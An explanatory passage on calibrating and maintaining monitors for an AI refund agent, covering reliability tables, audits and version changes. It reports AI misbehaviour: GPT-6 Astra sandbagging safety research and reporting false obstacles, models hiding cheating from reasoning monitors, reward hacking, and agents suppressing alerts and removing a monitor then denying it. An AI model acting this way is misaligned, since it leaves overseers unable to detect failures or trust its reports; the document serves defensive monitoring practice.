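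The team can check its probabilities with a reliability table, which groups runs by their stated probability and compares that probability with the share of runs in the group that turned out to be bad. If the payment ledger becomes slower and the share of good runs with a contradicted claim doubles from 2% to 4%, the formula still uses the old rates.

| Signals present | Average stated probability | Runs | Bad runs | Observed share |
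|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with at least one other signal | 79.7% | 712 | 476 | 66.9% |
| Fault report and classifier alert | 42.6% | 84 | 36 | 42.9% |
| Contradiction only | 10.7% | 3,948 | 224 | 5.7% |
| Fault report or classifier alert only | 2.8% | 5,775 | 168 | 2.9% |
| None | 0.1% | 89,481 | 96 | 0.1% |

The stated probabilities are too high in both rows with a contradiction and accurate in the others, so the claim check must be at fault. In practice, the figures in the bottom two rows would be estimates from the audit, and a small difference there could be due to chance.

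The Brier score summarises the accuracy of the probabilities in one number:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a bad run and 0 for a good one, and lower scores are better. Giving every run a probability of 1% would score 0.0099, and the shop's formula scored 0.0057 before the ledger slowed down. It now scores 0.0066, and refitting it with the new rates only lowers this to 0.0064. The score reflects both how accurate the probabilities are and how well they separate bad runs from good ones. Refitting corrects the probabilities, but it can't restore the information lost when contradictions became less reliable. To recover that information, the shop has to fix the claim check, probably by waiting longer for the ledger.

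Changing the threshold first would have been a serious mistake. With the slower ledger, alerts rise from 2,765 to 4,744 a week and precision falls to 16%. An overworked team might respond by raising the threshold to 12%, which would remove 3,948 alerts but miss 224 failures that the shop currently catches.

The test should use later weeks than the ones used to fit the formula, because the monitor will have to work on future runs. For example, the team can fit the formula on weeks 1 to 8 and test it on weeks 9 and 10. Splitting the runs from all ten weeks at random would put runs from the same payment outage in both sets, which would make the formula look better than it is.

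### Turning misses into probes

The team should turn each confirmed miss into a new controlled probe, but reserve some misses for testing only. If it adds a missed message to the classifier's training examples and then plants a close copy as a probe, a correct alert shows little more than that the classifier has memorized the message.

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes the company's account of how researchers noticed that, during safety research, the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. The monitors had not flagged this as misbehaviour, and in most sessions the model's reasoning showed no obvious decision to do poor work.

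The researchers then tested Astra on coding tasks that were matched except for being framed as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The team needed the comparison because a single poor result would have looked like ordinary failure. One OpenAI researcher says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggests that the model may have found the safety tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them.

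The refund shop can use matched probes in the same way. If reviewers suspect that the agent is less careful with complaints in French, the team can plant the same declined refund in both languages and compare the reports.

### When the model, prompt, tools or users change

The shop's rates describe one version of its agent at one time. Any of these changes can make them wrong:

| Change | Rates most likely to be wrong | First check |
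|---|---|---|
| New model | Fault reports, classifier alerts, reasoning-based checks | Replay known failures |
| New prompt or report form | Fault reports, fixed phrase rules | Whether software still reads every report |
| New tool or payment provider | Claim checks, recording coverage | Whether old field names and delays still apply |
| New products or customers | Base rate, classifier false alarms | Random audit of the new requests |

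The team should store the model, prompt and tool versions with every run and calculate false-alarm and missed-detection rates separately for each version. It should first run each new version on a small share of requests, so that a broken monitor affects fewer customers. Classifiers need particular care because some do much worse on unfamiliar tasks.

A new model can also make an unchanged monitor less effective, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that similar declines in future generations would probably soon leave the company much less confident in its current monitoring systems. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates, during training and before deployment, how easy a model is to monitor. OpenAI also ran its full set of monitorability tests on four older models so that readers can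 compare versions on the same tests.

Live rates alone can't show whether a new agent is better, because the requests may also have changed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes having each model continue de-identified conversations from real use, starting at the same point. For agents, another language model simulates the tools' replies using recorded calls and a snapshot of the software project. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in these replies can let the model tell it is being tested. The refund shop has simpler tools and could replay the same 500 requests against the payment server's test mode.

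Before a new monitor replaces the old one, both should monitor the same live runs. The team then needs to review only the runs on which the monitors disagree to compare how many failures each catches. Suppose 465 runs raise an alert only in the old monitor and 40 of them are failures, while 300 raise an alert only in the new one and 90 are failures. The new monitor catches 50 more failures with 165 fewer alerts. Failures that both monitors miss don't affect this comparison, so the team still needs a random audit to estimate recall.

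The usual audit of 1,000 unflagged runs is too small to reveal most changes quickly. Suppose the share of unflagged runs that are bad doubles from 0.27% to 0.54%, and the team investigates when an audit finds so many misses that the old rate would produce at least that many less than 5% of the time. The team would notice the doubling only about 30% of the time with 1,000 audited runs, compared with about 80% with 4,000. After a major change, it should therefore audit about 4,000 unflagged runs of the new version, then return to 1,000 once it knows the new rates.

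### What feedback may reach the agent

The shop can use every confirmed error to correct its monitor. Training the agent on the monitor's score is different because it would reward any behaviour that lowers the score, whether the agent fails less or makes its failures harder to detect.

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported training a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalising it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention, so the monitor missed some of the cheating.

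Later work suggests that monitoring can deteriorate even when nobody penalises the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models with rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour. The models cheated at least 59% of the time on coding tasks and at least 93% on two other kinds of task. In some cases, their reasoning shrank to short, uninformative phrases while they still cheated in their output. The paper scores monitors by multiplying recall by the share of good cases correctly left unflagged. The highest score was 0.34, barely above the 0.25 expected from flagging half of all runs at random.

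The effect of grading a model's reasoning during training may depend on how strong the pressure is. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI reports that some automated graders accidentally had access to models' reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model with rewards. The evidence made OpenAI less worried about these incidents, but it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning harder to monitor. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

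OpenAI kept its policy of avoiding such grading, and as of September 2026 its stated practice was to keep the model's reasoning hidden from automated graders. The accidents show that a policy isn't enough, because an ordinary software error can expose the reasoning to a grader. According to Diario TI, Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against the monitor that looks for cheating in their training runs. A company can follow either practice and still reward honesty separately, as OpenAI does with its confession training.

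The refund shop can create a weaker form of the same pressure without training anything. If it tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest alerts, that prompt may produce fewer failed refunds, or it may lead the agent to write "Your refund is all taken care of", which the classifier has never learned to flag. The shop should choose prompts by ledger results and audited failures instead.

The shop can safely use a confirmed failure to repair a tool or clarify an instruction, but it should not tell the agent which phrases trigger an alert. It should also reserve at least one check whose results never inform decisions about prompts or models, so that it can still tell whether the other checks have become easier to satisfy.

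### Signs that the feedback loop is failing

A fall in alerts is good news only if the audit also finds fewer misses. Suppose that confirmed failures drop from 736 to 370 a week while the audit still finds three bad runs per 1,000 unflagged ones. The dashboard would show an improvement, but the shop would still be missing almost 300 failures a week, and the monitor's recall, the share of failures it catches, would have fallen from 72% to about 56%.

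The agent itself can cause a sudden fall in alerts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that one agent suppressed automatic security alerts on 3 October because it treated an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering the alerts too. Three days later, another agent removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied doing so. When alerts fall suddenly, the refund shop should plant a failure that the monitor used to catch and check that the alert still arrives.

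Reviewers who always agree are another warning sign. If two people reach the same verdict in all 200 double-checked cases, the cases may be easy, the second reviewer may have seen the first verdict, or both may be accepting whatever the monitor suggests. The shop can test this by hiding the monitor's score and adding traces altered to contain known failures. If both reviewers miss the same planted failures, their agreement is weak evidence that their verdicts are correct.

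Fault reports can also drop sharply after a model update. At the invented rates, the agent reports a fault in about 1,190 runs a week. If this falls to 60 after the update, the team should first check that its software can still read the reports. It should then compare the number of failed refunds in the ledger before and after the update. If that number hasn't changed, the agent has stopped reporting most of its faults, and the shop should stop using the old likelihood ratio for fault reports until it has measured a new one.
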